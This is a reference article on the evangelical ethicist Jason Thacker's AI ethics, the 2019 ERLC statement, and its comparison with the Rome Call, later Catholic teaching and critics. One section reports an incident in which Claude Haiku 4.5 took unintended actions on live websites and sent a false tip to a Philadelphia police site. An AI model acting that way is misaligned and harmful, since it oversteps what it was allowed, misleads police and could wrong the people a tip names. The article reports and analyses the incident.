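# Jason Thacker in religious AI ethics: comparisons, influence and criticism

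## Who is Jason Thacker, and what does he teach about AI?

Jason Thacker is an American Southern Baptist ethicist who writes about technology for evangelical Protestants. He led the drafting of "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles", which a group of church leaders and scholars issued in 2019, and wrote *The Age of AI* (2020), a short book for lay readers. Both works are based on the claim that human worth comes from God, who made only human beings in his image, so no machine can acquire that worth or take over the responsibilities that go with it.

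Thacker works within the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. SBC churches govern themselves, so the national bodies can advise congregations but not command them. Thacker has served since 2014 at one of those bodies, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which handles public policy and ethics. He was its creative director when the statement appeared. According to his Boyce College faculty profile, *Jason Thacker*, he began teaching there as an adjunct in 2021 and joined the faculty in June 2023. Boyce is the undergraduate college of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, where Thacker earned his doctorate.

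In mid-2026 he was assistant professor of philosophy and ethics at the seminary and college, as well as senior fellow and director of the ERLC's Research Institute (Waggoner, 2026, *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry*). His fellowship is in bioethics, and ERLC's *Jason Thacker*, an earlier staff profile, lists abortion, reproductive technology and euthanasia among its subjects. His work on these subjects and on AI shares the premise that a person's worth does not depend on what the person can do.

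### The 2019 statement

The ERLC released the statement on 11 April 2019 at an event in Washington, about ten months before the launch of the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics. Boyce College names Thacker as project leader and lead drafter. The ERLC assembled specialists in medicine, law, foreign policy, theology, business and technology to draft the principles, so the statement contains positions Thacker was willing to put forward with others, but not always in his own words.

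Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) counted about 65 signatories at the launch, while the ERLC reported more than 60. Later counts, including the one Waggoner uses, put the number at over 70. The signatures did not bind any church to anything. J. D. Greear, then president of the SBC, signed, as did four of his predecessors. So did evangelicals from institutions outside the convention, including Richard Mouw of Fuller Theological Seminary and Jim Daly, president of the family ministry Focus on the Family. Mark Galli, the editor in chief of Christianity Today, also signed, which is relevant to the magazine's rather warm report.

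The document has a preamble and twelve articles, each with an affirmation, a denial and a list of Bible passages. Evangelicals had used this form before. Christianity Today's *The Bible and Current Issues* (1987) reprinted parts of the "Chicago Statement on Application of Scripture", in which some 300 scholars who believed the Bible to be without error affirmed, for example, God's special concern for the poor and denied that civil governments could establish the kingdom of God. The affirmation states what the signatories believe, and the denial rules out a conclusion that someone might otherwise draw from it. In Article 2 of the AI statement, the signatories affirm that AI development is "a demonstration of the unique creative abilities of human beings", which could be read on its own as plain enthusiasm, but they also deny "that the use of AI is morally neutral".

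### The argument from the image of God

When his book came out in 2020, Thacker told the ERLC that he feared Christians "buying the lie that we are nothing more than machines", not AI itself. He was referring to materialism, the view that a human being is only matter. In its published case for the statement, the ERLC argues that if people are only complicated machines, their value depends on their economic contribution, and those who contribute more are worth more. The ERLC rejects materialism and holds that people have dignity because God created each of them in his image, as Genesis teaches.

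Much then depends on what the "image" of God is. The ERLC's essay grants that humans have unusual attributes, such as high-level reason, but ties their worth to the "status and role" that God gave them. This matters for AI because, if the power to reason made people valuable, a machine that reasoned well would have some claim to the same value, and a person with advanced dementia would have a weaker one. Neither follows if human worth rests on a status that God confers. After the release of ChatGPT, Thacker said in the ChurchLeaders interview *ChatGPT and Christian Ethics* that advanced AI had "fundamentally challenged much of what we have assumed about the uniqueness of humanity". On his own premises, that challenge applies to human abilities and does not affect human dignity.

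The word "role" is harder to apply to every human than "status". Wood (2020), in *The Age of AI*, a review of the book, quotes Thacker on the "specific jobs and responsibilities" that God gave to humanity, but an infant cannot perform a job. The argument seems to need the role to belong to humankind as a whole, so that each member has the status whether or not they can do the work. Because the argument rests entirely on God's decision, no advance in machine ability could count against it, but it offers little to a reader who does not already accept Genesis.

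This status carries responsibility. In Article 1 the signatories deny that technology should ever "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity, or that anyone should assign it moral agency, meaning the capacity to make moral choices and answer for them. On this view AI is a tool, and people are to blame for what it does. The ERLC's launch explainer classed self-driving cars as "artificial moral agents", which fits poorly with Article 1. But it leaves the moral questions about such cars to humans, so the conflict is probably one of wording.

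Thacker teaches that AI can do real good because it comes from human creativity, which he believes survived humanity's fall into sin. In the book, he defines technology as a tool that "helps us live out our God-given callings". In Article 4, the signatories call medical advances expressions of God's "common grace", meaning his kindness to believers and unbelievers alike. They also deny that anything but Jesus Christ can finally end death and disease, a point Thacker summarized in 2020 as "AI is not a savior."

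The last part of the argument concerns providence, the doctrine that God governs history. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* quotes the preamble, in which the signatories tell Christians that they "must not fear the future or any technological development" because God is sovereign and nothing will supplant his image in human beings. The signatories take God to guarantee that no invention will defeat his plan or displace humanity. This gives Christians a reason to act without panic, but it doesn't imply that AI will turn out to be safe. The signatories also acknowledge risks if people use AI "without wisdom and care", and wars and plagues have taken place under the same providence.

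### How the articles apply it

Article 3 deals with responsibility in ordinary decisions. The signatories accept that AI may "inform and aid" people's moral reasoning and decisions, but deny that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any existing or future AI. The word "can" makes this more than a rule of conduct, because it means that a hospital or court that lets software decide is still responsible, whatever its procedures say. The signatories add that God will judge only humanity, for its own actions and for "that of the tools we create", which places makers under judgment alongside users.

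The same reasoning applies to war. Under Article 10, the use of AI in warfare must follow "love of neighbor and the principles of just war", the tradition that limits when and how states may fight. The signatories also deny "that human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI", which keeps people responsible for killings by AI weapons but does not ban the weapons. According to IACE's *The Age of AI*, a 2026 review of Thacker's book by Raymond Stewart for a Christian education site, Thacker supports developing AI weapons as a deterrent because others will build them anyway. Stewart found this argument too hasty, since nobody would reason that way about biological weapons.

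The signatories also accept more security uses of AI than a reader might expect. In Article 9 they affirm "legitimate applications in policing, intelligence, surveillance, investigation", and they reject only uses that seek to "dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm our fellow human beings". The effect of that limit depends largely on who decides when surveillance depersonalizes people. Thacker gave one example in a Christianity Today article on AI surveillance in China, where he wrote that religious freedom includes the freedom "to be seen as more than just data".

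Article 8 treats privacy and personal property as "intertwined individual rights" that neither states nor companies may violate. The signatories call consent "requisite" but deny that even informed consent is the only ethical standard for collecting and exploiting personal data, so a company could obtain a user's agreement and still do wrong. They do not explicitly say why, but the image-of-God argument suggests that people cannot sign away the dignity God gave them.

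Article 7, on work, rests almost entirely on the argument about dignity. The signatories describe work as "part of God's plan for human beings" but deny that human worth "is reducible to an individual's economic contributions to society alone". On this view, a person who loses a job to a machine loses income and perhaps a calling, but is worth as much as before.

Article 6 rests instead on a traditional Christian teaching about sex. The signatories affirm "the goodness of God's design for human sexuality" and deny that "the pursuit of sexual pleasure" can justify developing or using AI. This premise would rule out a sex robot even if nobody could point to a victim. Stewart noted that Thacker had expected realistic robots, whereas the trouble by 2026 was chatbots that altered photographs to undress real people, including children. The argument from dignity would have been enough to condemn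 that abuse.

In Article 12 the signatories affirm that AI will develop in ways "we cannot currently imagine or understand", but they deny that it "will make us more or less human", or that it will ever reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers". They can rule this out without knowing what future machines will be able to do because they believe that worth does not depend on ability, in machines or in people.

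### Is technology neutral?

This work contains an apparent contradiction. The statement denies that the use of AI is morally neutral. Yet Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay on a theological website, quotes page 26 of *The Age of AI* as saying "Technology is amoral but acts as a catalyst". The quoted passage adds that technology is neither good nor evil in itself, though people can design and use it for either. In ordinary English, "amoral" and "morally neutral" mean nearly the same thing.

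Thacker evidently did not see these claims as contradictory. In a passage on Bible Gateway, apparently from the book's first chapter, he argues that sin lies in how people choose to use a sword, not in the sword itself, even if someone designed it for evil. A few lines later he writes that technology "is not morally neutral" because every use of it changes people somewhat. A tool can be "amoral", in that it makes no choices and so cannot sin, and still not be neutral, because it changes the person who uses it. Article 2 is consistent with both claims, since it concerns the *use* of AI, which is always a person's act. The writers at Christ Over All, who quote the "amoral" sentence with approval, also hold that technology is never neutral.

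At the launch in 2019, Thacker said that Scripture never condemns the tool and that "It is human beings that are evil and sinful and broken." His remark is about users, and largely leaves out the values that designers build into a product. Later texts address those values. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide by the commission's research team, describes AI as carrying the wider culture's preference for efficiency and convenience. The *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), published by Lifeway, the SBC's publishing house, with Thacker as principal drafter, goes further, saying that all tools have a design and purpose that "reflect and push the values of their creators". That is a stronger claim than calling technology a catalyst. It is compatible with the older view, since the creators are still human and answerable, but the emphasis has moved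 from the sins of users to the effects of tools on everyone who uses them.

### Advanced AI and catastrophic risk

Thacker wrote early about AI's more distant prospects. The last chapter of *The Age of AI* considers artificial general intelligence, according to a review in DTS Voice, and Stewart found passages on the automation of nearly all jobs and on the "singularity", the point at which self-improving machines escape human control. In his closing thoughts, Thacker wrote that the greatest danger "is not humanity designing an AI system that will take over ..." but people using AI in ways that dishonor God and one another. He did not say that a takeover was impossible. Unlike the argument about dignity, which does not depend on what machines can do, this ranking of dangers is a factual judgment. He made it more than two years before ChatGPT, when his usual examples of AI were Siri and Alexa.

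The Brentwood Statement, from June 2026, is the most recent major text with his name on it. It warns ministers against handing sermons, counseling and discipleship to chatbots, and it refers to "powerful" systems and a pace of change that leaves many people fearful. It doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, loss of human control or catastrophe. It offers the same reassurance as in 2019, that God is in control of the development of AI and nothing "will be created that surprises Him". Since the subject was church ministry, the omission is weak evidence of what Thacker expects. No statement of his own from 2025 or 2026 on general intelligence or catastrophic risk has come to light, so there are no good grounds for saying that he has revised his 2020 ranking, or that he has reconsidered it and kept it.

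## How does his approach differ from the Rome Call and later Catholic teaching?

Thacker and the Rome Call for AI Ethics agree that people must answer for what machines do. They justify that claim differently and address different audiences. The 2019 statement gives evangelicals reasons from the Bible. The Rome Call is a pledge that a company or government can sign without holding any religious belief, even though a Vatican body launched it. Since 2025 the Vatican has also issued openly theological teaching on AI, which is closer to Thacker's position than the Rome Call is on some points and further from it on others.

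### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies bioethics and the defense of human life for the Catholic Church, held a conference on AI in Rome in February 2020. Pope Francis was ill, so Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president, read the pope's address. On 28 February Paglia became one of the Rome Call's first five signatories. The others were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly, an executive vice-president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the director general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for technological innovation.

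In AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*, Cory Labrecque, an Academy member who was in the audience, says the Call is not an official Academy document, although Church leaders led the project and submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. He credits the text to leading experts on AI, some of them Academy members. The Call is therefore a poor guide to Catholic doctrine, and comparing it with the 2019 statement is not a comparison of two churches.

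The Rome Call has three main parts. On ethics, it calls for AI that respects the equal dignity of every person. On education, it calls for new school curricula and for teaching that reaches the elderly and disabled as well as the young. On rights, it calls for regulation to protect people, especially the weak, and the natural environment.

The Rome Call then lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. AI systems must be explainable, reliable and secure, and they must respect users' privacy. Their makers must consider the needs of all human beings, and those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and without bias. The Call uses the term "algor-ethics" for this program of building ethical principles into AI from the design stage.

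Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call at a Vatican ceremony in January 2023 (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England in April 2024 and, according to Light of Truth, praised its emphasis on "the dignity of every human being". A rabbi or an imam could hardly have signed the 2019 statement, because it presents Jesus Christ as the only savior.

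### Scripture and human rights

The fullest comparison of the two documents is by Smeltzer (2022), in *A Christian Ethic for AI?*, an undergraduate honors thesis at Baylor University. It is less authoritative than specialist scholarship, but Smeltzer read both texts closely. She found that they differ in breadth, practicality, audience, sources of authority and purpose. The difference in purpose largely explains the differences in practicality, audience and sources of authority. The ERLC wanted to prepare churches for AI, so it wrote for evangelicals and cited only the Bible. The Call was meant to get everyone involved in AI to accept a common set of commitments, so it cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentioned God.

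Smeltzer explains why a Vatican body would promote such a text by pointing to natural law, the Catholic teaching that human reason can discover moral truths without relying on scripture. If God gave everyone that ability, then the diplomats of 1948 were using it when they agreed that all people are equal in dignity, whatever their religion. A Catholic can therefore cite the Universal Declaration as a product of God-given reason, and an atheist can cite it for other reasons. The Call does not state this argument, so the link to natural law is Smeltzer's reconstruction, though a plausible one.

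If someone asks why human beings have equal dignity, the Call's signatories can answer only that many nations have agreed that they do. Thacker can give a reason, but it will persuade only people who accept Genesis. This difference also affects what each group can say about machines. The Call declares that all humans have dignity, which leaves open whether something else might have it. The signatories of the 2019 statement deny that any future machine could.

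The two documents also differ in subject matter, though both cover privacy, bias and responsibility. The 2019 statement adds sexuality, war and salvation, none of which appears among the Call's six principles, and the Call adds education and the environment. Smeltzer counted five uses of "environment" and six of "planet" in the Call and none in the 2019 statement, and concluded that this showed a "lack of concern for the natural world". Her conclusion goes too far, because the evangelical signatories affirm human "stewardship" in Article 1, and a short text on AI can leave out a subject without dismissing it.

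A more telling difference is how each weighs the individual against the community. Smeltzer reads Article 8 as protecting individual rights even when a government is pursuing the common good. In its section on education, the Call asks people to seek the good of the community even when they gain nothing themselves. These positions don't contradict each other, but they would lead to different answers if, say, a public health agency wanted medical records without patients' consent.

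In her last chapter, Smeltzer argues that the similarities matter more than the differences. Both groups welcome technology as a product of human creativity and want to protect vulnerable people. Both also put human beings above machines, treat all people as equal in dignity and make human welfare the main test of AI. She concludes that there is a "distinctly Christian" view of AI. She doesn't consider it exclusive, because she found much the same principles in documents from the US, British and Australian governments, the European Parliament and the engineering association IEEE. But if secular bodies reach the same rules, only the reasoning behind the view makes it Christian, and her two documents differ most in their reasoning.

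Smeltzer also suggests that a Christian could accept transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance human abilities, within limits that both documents leave unclear. This is doubtful for the evangelical document, because its signatories reject in Article 4 a materialist worldview that treats medical AI as a way of improving or completing human beings.

### What signing commits anyone to

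In *The call*, signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics "commit to follow and comply with" the six principles. That commitment sounds stricter than anything in the 2019 statement, whose signatories only affirm and deny beliefs. Critics have asked what compliance would involve.

Smeltzer reports that two technology journalists criticized the pledge early on. Simon Chandler, in Forbes, called it "a glorified PR stunt" because it came with no timetable, meetings or projects. He also thought its terms were too loose. Facebook, for example, could claim to respect "privacy" because it hides users' pages from strangers, even though it tracks what those users do elsewhere online. Thomas Macaulay of The Next Web wanted legal restrictions and independent oversight, and feared that the pledge could do harm because regulators might look less closely at its signatories.

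The research director of AI and Faith, a multi-faith group working on AI ethics, reached a similar verdict more systematically. In AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics* he compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organizations, in which he had identified over 40 categories of principle. The Call was among the briefest. Its reliability principle amounts to a requirement that reliable systems work reliably, and it has no rule against harming people. It also sets no consequences for signatories that break their commitments, whereas a European Commission expert group had called for accessible ways to obtain redress. The Call's website now lists the third principle as "Accountability" instead of "Responsibility", but the change added no penalty.

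He also complained that the Rome Call left out religion, which puzzled him because the Vatican had led the project. He cited the rule in Deuteronomy that anyone who builds a house must put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. Rabbis have extended the verse into a general duty to build safely. His example counts against the idea that leaving out scripture makes a text more practical, because the biblical rule is far more concrete than any of the Call's six principles.

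The Call's defenders reply that it was only a beginning. Catholic News Agency noted that its drafters call it "a step forward" toward shared language and solutions. The agency also found some concrete recommendations in it, such as that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Smeltzer thinks the critics "assume more than the Call intends", and she cites the AI specialist Lance Eliot, who argued that fear of public criticism from the Church would keep companies honest. His argument works only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken the pledge, and the vague wording makes that difficult. The "first step" defense is also weaker now than it was in 2020. More signatories have joined, and an addendum followed at Hiroshima in 2024, but adding signatories doesn't resolve the complaint about enforcement.

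The 2019 statement is open to much of the same criticism as the Rome Call. Smeltzer rated it less practical than the Call because it offers principles for thinking about AI but no steps for acting on them. Its ban on surveillance that would "depersonalize" people is as open to interpretation as anything in the Call. It also has no penalties, and the SBC could not have enforced any. But some of its denials are fairly definite, such as the one about consent in Article 8.

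Macaulay's worry about regulators hardly applies to it either, because it gave no technology company a seal of approval. A pledge meant to change what Microsoft and IBM build needs sanctions more than a text meant to shape what believers think, which can work without them if pastors teach it.

### A test case: the false tip

An incident from 2026 shows how far each document reaches. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody at the company intended. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the tip had been marked as spam, but that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting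 it "unacceptable". Both documents predate the incident, and applying them to it is this reference's own step, not a position that Thacker or the Call's drafters have published.

The Call's third principle assigns responsibility to whoever designs and deploys a system. Anthropic did both here, so it is clearly responsible. A model that invents a tip also fails the Call's reliability requirement. The Call gives much less guidance on what should happen next. Its transparency principle requires systems to be explainable and their makers to be open, but the Call sets no deadline for telling the police. It also provides no remedy for detectives who waste time on a false lead, or for a person whom such a tip might accuse.

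The 2019 signatories would deny that the model was at fault, because they believe that only humans have moral agency. Under Article 3, Anthropic could not shift the blame to Claude, and God will judge people for the actions of the tools they create. That includes the company's staff, even though none of them wanted a false tip. But the article does not help anyone decide whether the fault lies with the engineer who wrote the test, the manager who allowed live internet access or the executives who set the pace of work, and the Philadelphia police cannot act on divine judgment.

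Both groups hold humans responsible but leave open what those humans owed to others beforehand. The parapet rule from Deuteronomy fits the case better than either text. Under that rule, a builder is responsible for failing to take precautions against a foreseeable fall, even if he meant no harm. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents, but by the biblical standard some such barrier should already have been in place.

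### Catholic teaching since 2025

Two later Catholic documents have far more authority within the Church than the Rome Call. In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Its central claim about human worth is very close to Thacker's: a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or achievements, so it remains intact in an unborn child or someone who is unconscious. *Antiqua et Nova* also says that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent.

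Unlike Thacker, *Antiqua et Nova* builds much of its argument on an account of human intelligence, which it describes as the work of a creature that has a body, lives in relationships and seeks the truth. It says AI performs tasks without understanding in that full sense. This gives Catholics a second way to distinguish people from machines, which draws on philosophy and could interest a reader who does not accept Genesis. It also exposes them to disputes about what machines can do, which Thacker's argument avoids.

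Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a papal letter of high teaching authority. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. The Holy See's press office published the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) ten days later. The encyclical is openly religious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Leo presenting the choice about technology as one between "constructing Babel or rebuilding Jerusalem".

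Leo also denies that technology is ever neutral. According to Catholic World Report's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he insists that the design of AI matters as well as its use. This was not a new position for the Vatican, since Francis had already said in 2020 that new technologies are neither neutral nor value-free. Thacker's view has changed more, and he and Leo now differ little on this question. Thacker first stressed the sins of users, but had moved to a broader view of tools by the time of the Brentwood Statement, which appeared a few weeks after the encyclical.

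Leo gives much more attention to institutions than Thacker, who usually starts with the human heart. Catholic World Report quotes Leo's warning that making AI more moral will not be enough if only "a few" people decide what counts as moral, and his view that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data. He wants regulation and shared standards of social justice. His warning could also apply to the Rome Call, whose first signatories included two of the world's largest technology companies. The 2019 signatories do reject the use of data to "strengthen the powerful, or demean the weak", but they say little about who owns the technology or how to spread its benefits.

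Thacker and Catholic teaching also differ widely on war. *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church* (Trębski, 2025) lists the rejection of autonomous weapons among the distinctive Catholic positions. The 2019 signatories do not call for a ban on any weapon, and Thacker has defended AI weapons as a deterrent. These positions are not exact opposites, since a weapon can use AI and still leave the decision to kill with a soldier. WORLD's *Theology and technology*, which includes Thacker's concerns about drones and cyberattacks, groups Pope Francis with the Southern Baptists because both want humans to keep making human decisions. Even so, a government deciding whether to fund such weapons would get different advice from Rome than from Thacker.

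The encyclical is therefore closer than the Rome Call to Thacker's approach in religious content, and it almost agrees with him on neutrality. They still disagree about authority, because Leo writes as pope, within the tradition of Catholic social teaching, and evangelicals do not accept papal teaching as binding.

### How evangelicals responded

Some evangelicals did not see this as an obstacle. Russell Moore, who headed the ERLC when it released the 2019 statement, called the encyclical "a protest this Protestant can gladly join" in Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*. He agreed with Leo that the greater danger is that people will become more like machines, a fear close to one Thacker expressed in 2020. Donald Sweeting rejected papal authority but still urged evangelicals to listen, in Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's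 AI warning*. He wrote that evangelicals weigh such statements mainly by scripture, but also by wisdom and natural law. If he is right, the Bible-based evangelical ethic and the Catholic ethic of reason differ in emphasis.

Sharper Iron's *Christian Theologians React to the Pope’s AI Warning* (2026) quotes Christianity Today's finding that Protestant responses "skewed somewhat critical". In Mere Orthodoxy's *Magnifica Humanitas* collection, Matthew Schultz wrote of the encyclical's "failures". He expected people to get used to learning the Nicene Creed from chatbots, and asked whether Leo was ready to address people whose faith had been formed that way. His objection comes from a concern about discipleship that is also prominent in the Brentwood Statement.

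A writer at Mind Matters (2026) also expressed some frustration at the attention the pope received, arguing that Southern Baptists had already addressed his points in a 2023 resolution and adding, "We just haven't had the audience that the Pope has!"

Thacker does not appear to have published a response. Moore's praise cannot be treated as Thacker's view, since Moore had left the ERLC by 2021 and speaks for himself.

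Evangelicals had by then also tried something closer to the Rome Call's method. In October 2025 a group of Christian and Jewish leaders and scholars, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a joint statement on AI ethics in Rome. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *The Discipline of Algorethics* says the statement harked back to the Call, but it is a separate document with its own signatories. The president's signature shows that evangelical belief does not require a leader to work only through evangelical statements. It is weaker evidence about Thacker's own denomination, because the SBC does not belong to the association.

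## What do other Christian technologists and secular critics make of it?

Most of the published criticism concerns the 2019 statement, not Thacker's own books, and most of it comes from other Christians. Several of these critics work with AI, and two belonged to the same multi-faith group as Thacker.

### AI and Faith, and Christians who build AI

AI and Faith brings together technologists, scholars and clergy from several religions. Thacker was one of its Founding Experts, and in late 2019 he defended the statement in *Nine Months Later*, an article on the group's website. In a note below the article, the editors explain that he and other Founding Experts were tracking the AI principles that religious bodies issued. The group considered publicizing both these statements and critiques of them part of its mission.

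As a forum, AI and Faith doesn't have to agree with what it publishes, whereas a denominational body that asks leaders to sign a text has to settle on one position first. AI and Faith could therefore include Thacker along with David Brenner and Elias Kruger, two founding members who criticized his statement. Its *Review* of *The Age of AI* recommends Thacker's book to anyone curious about how AI looks from a Christian perspective.

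People of different faiths have to leave a good deal out when they try to agree on a text. The joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome in October 2025 sets five guardrails, which Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* lists as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. The president of BioLogos, an evangelical science-and-faith organization, signed it, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Thacker could probably accept all five headings, but none of them mentions salvation or sexual ethics, which he and his fellow drafters both addressed in explicit denials.

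Other Christians focus on building products. Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed company in Colorado, provides software and AI tools to churches and large religious nonprofits. Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, said of AI in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* in November 2026, "We are called to shape it." Billings led development of a benchmark that measures how AI contributes to people's well-being, and the company holds an annual hackathon for developers. FaithTech, a network of Christians who work in technology, also encourages its members to build things together.

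A benchmark gives engineers something to test, which the 2019 statement does not. But Gloo has a commercial interest in persuading churches that they can't stay out of AI. Some religious products go much further than church software. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, describes Jesus Interactive, which advertises "Heaven at your fingertips" on its home page and whose promoters call the avatar "a devotional interface", not a theological claim. Thacker does not seem to have commented on it, though the Brentwood Statement's warning about chatbots suggests he would object.

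However, Thacker does work with technologists. Calvin University's *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI* lists him as a contributor to a book of that title, edited by the computer scientist Derek Schuurman.

### Would it hold back medicine and self-driving cars?

Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and a biomedical scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, was glad to see religious leaders thinking about AI but called their statement "disappointing" in The Wall Street Journal (2019). He warned that "imprecise ethical cautions could cost lives." His team used machine learning to study why drugs become toxic and to determine which kidneys surgeons could safely transplant.

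Swamidass's first example was Article 8, where the signatories call informed consent "requisite" for collecting personal data. But US rules let an ethics board waive consent for some low-risk medical studies, such as research on old hospital records when tracing every patient would be impractical. Swamidass argued that the signatories had raised "a poorly considered religious barrier" to work like his by failing to mention waivers.

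The statement could not have stopped his research, because it isn't binding, but a patient or hospital trustee who took Article 8 literally might still oppose an ethical study. A defender could answer that the signatories also want medical AI to follow the basic principles of medical ethics, as Smeltzer notes, and that those principles allow waivers. This reading is reasonable, but no one on the ERLC's side appears to have offered it, and a short clause in Article 8 would have made it unnecessary.

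Swamidass also raised the example of self-driving cars. Before a crash, a car might have to "choose" between hitting a pedestrian and endangering its passengers by swerving. He thought the signatories seemed to oppose leaving such a decision to AI, though he admitted their position was unclear. He feared this opposition could lead to needless bans on technology that saves lives.

Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). He read Article 3 as a claim about blame. He argued that the people who program a car make its decisions "ahead of time" and remain responsible if those decisions turn out to be wrong. This holds even if they let huge quantities of data determine how the car behaves, since they chose to do that too. On his reading, the signatories allow self-driving cars but hold their makers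 responsible for what the cars do.

Bartlett is probably right about what the drafters meant, but he goes too far in calling the document "very clear". Responsibility can mean either the blame for a decision or the job of making it. The signatories deny that humans "can or should cede" their "accountability or responsibilities", and the plural "responsibilities" sounds more like duties than blame. There is also little reason to say that nobody should hand over responsibility if nobody can. The wording permits Swamidass's reading that the article is about who makes the decision.

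Swamidass had a third complaint, which Bartlett didn't address. In Article 12, the signatories affirm that "God alone has the power to create life." Swamidass recognized this as a traditional way of honoring God, but thought that in a document about AI it seemed to make artificial minds "either impossible or immoral". He did not think any machine in 2019 came close to having a mind, but he wanted Christians to leave the question open. In Peaceful Science's *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence*, he invited readers to send him their questions.

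Some evidence supports his reading. The Christian Post reported that Russell Moore, speaking at the launch, said the idea that machines could replicate consciousness was flawed. Thacker does not need so strong a claim for his argument about dignity. But in Article 3 the signatories say that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency", which is a claim about what machines can do. Genesis does not obviously settle that claim, and the signatories give no other argument for it.

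### Would it permit too much?

In April 2019, Elias Kruger, a data scientist who writes the blog AI Theology, criticized Article 9, in which the signatories approve of AI in policing and surveillance but reject its use to harm people. Smeltzer reports that Kruger thought these positions contradicted each other, because using AI in policing guarantees "that it will be used to harm some."

They conflict only if every harm counts. Police officers who arrest a violent man harm him in one sense, but few Christians would say they have wronged him. The signatories presumably meant wrongful harm, but they didn't say which harms are wrongful, and a police chief deciding whether to buy face-recognition software would need to know. Officers could use such software with good intentions and still arrest an innocent person. Writing about China, Thacker condemned governments that use AI "to diminish dignity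 in minority groups". That case is easier because the harm is part of the purpose, and he does not appear to have answered Kruger's harder one.

Christopher Jones makes a broader criticism of evangelicals in *American Evangelicals Long for the Embrace of the Machine God*, published in Mere Orthodoxy. Jones teaches history at Union University, a Baptist institution in Tennessee, so he works close to the community he criticizes. He thinks evangelicals have embraced AI because they trust free markets, crave certainty and hold beliefs that leave them with few defenses against it.

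One of these beliefs is that morality is mainly a matter of individual choice. Jones argues that people who think this way will regard a tool as neutral and ask only whether someone uses it well. He cites the 2019 statement, in which the signatories call AI an example of obedience to God when people use it "in accordance with God's moral will". He adds that many evangelicals distrust natural law, so they are unlikely to ask whether a technology has a purpose of its own. If the Bible doesn't forbid pastors from writing sermons with ChatGPT, they may conclude that it's fine.

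Jones reads the statement selectively, since its signatories deny in the same article that the use of AI is morally neutral. His reading is also unfair to Thacker, whom he doesn't name and who argued in 2020 that using technology changes people. The Brentwood Statement, published by Lifeway (2026), answers Jones more directly. Its signatories call all technologies "deeply formative" and urge Christians to resist the pursuit of efficiency and convenience "at any cost".

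But Jones identifies a real gap in the 2019 text. A person could follow every article, remain fully accountable for each decision, and still lose the ability to think through a hard question without a chatbot. The signatories warned against misusing AI but paid little attention to what ordinary, permitted use might do to the user over several years.

Much Christian resistance to AI has nothing to do with Thacker. Jones mentions the pastor John Piper, who has spoken out against using AI for sermons, and The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website that refuses submissions written with AI. *Conscientious AI objectors* (Sol, 2026) describes human resources departments preparing for employees who refuse to use AI at work on religious grounds. These people object to particular uses of AI. On sermons, at least, Thacker's position in 2026 is fairly close to Piper's.

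Christian scholars do not agree that evangelicals are too enthusiastic. In TaxProf Blog's *A Theological Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell Bahnsen of Westmont College criticizes both "Luddites and Technocrats" and says the typical Christian response lacks "depth and prudence".

### Is it too thin, and did anyone ask the experts?

Some of the more sympathetic critics thought the statement left too much out. Brenner, an attorney, welcomed it as a claim to "a seat at the AI ethics table" but told Christianity Today that it was stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do for society. Michael Paulus, who taught information studies at Seattle Pacific University, wished it were more diverse "theologically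 as well as technologically".

Parker's remark about sin is the most interesting of these. Thacker had spoken at the launch about the sins of people who use tools, but Parker asked about the people who make them. For example, an engineer may cut corners to meet a deadline, or a company may decide not to look for a flaw that would be expensive to fix.

Parker's wish for a positive vision is easier to meet. Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity, Artificial Intelligence & National Security* (2019) reports that a signatory who spoke at the launch called technology "God's gift for the advance of humanity" and hoped it would relieve poverty and hardship. But those were one speaker's remarks, and the statement itself gives more space to what AI must not do or replace.

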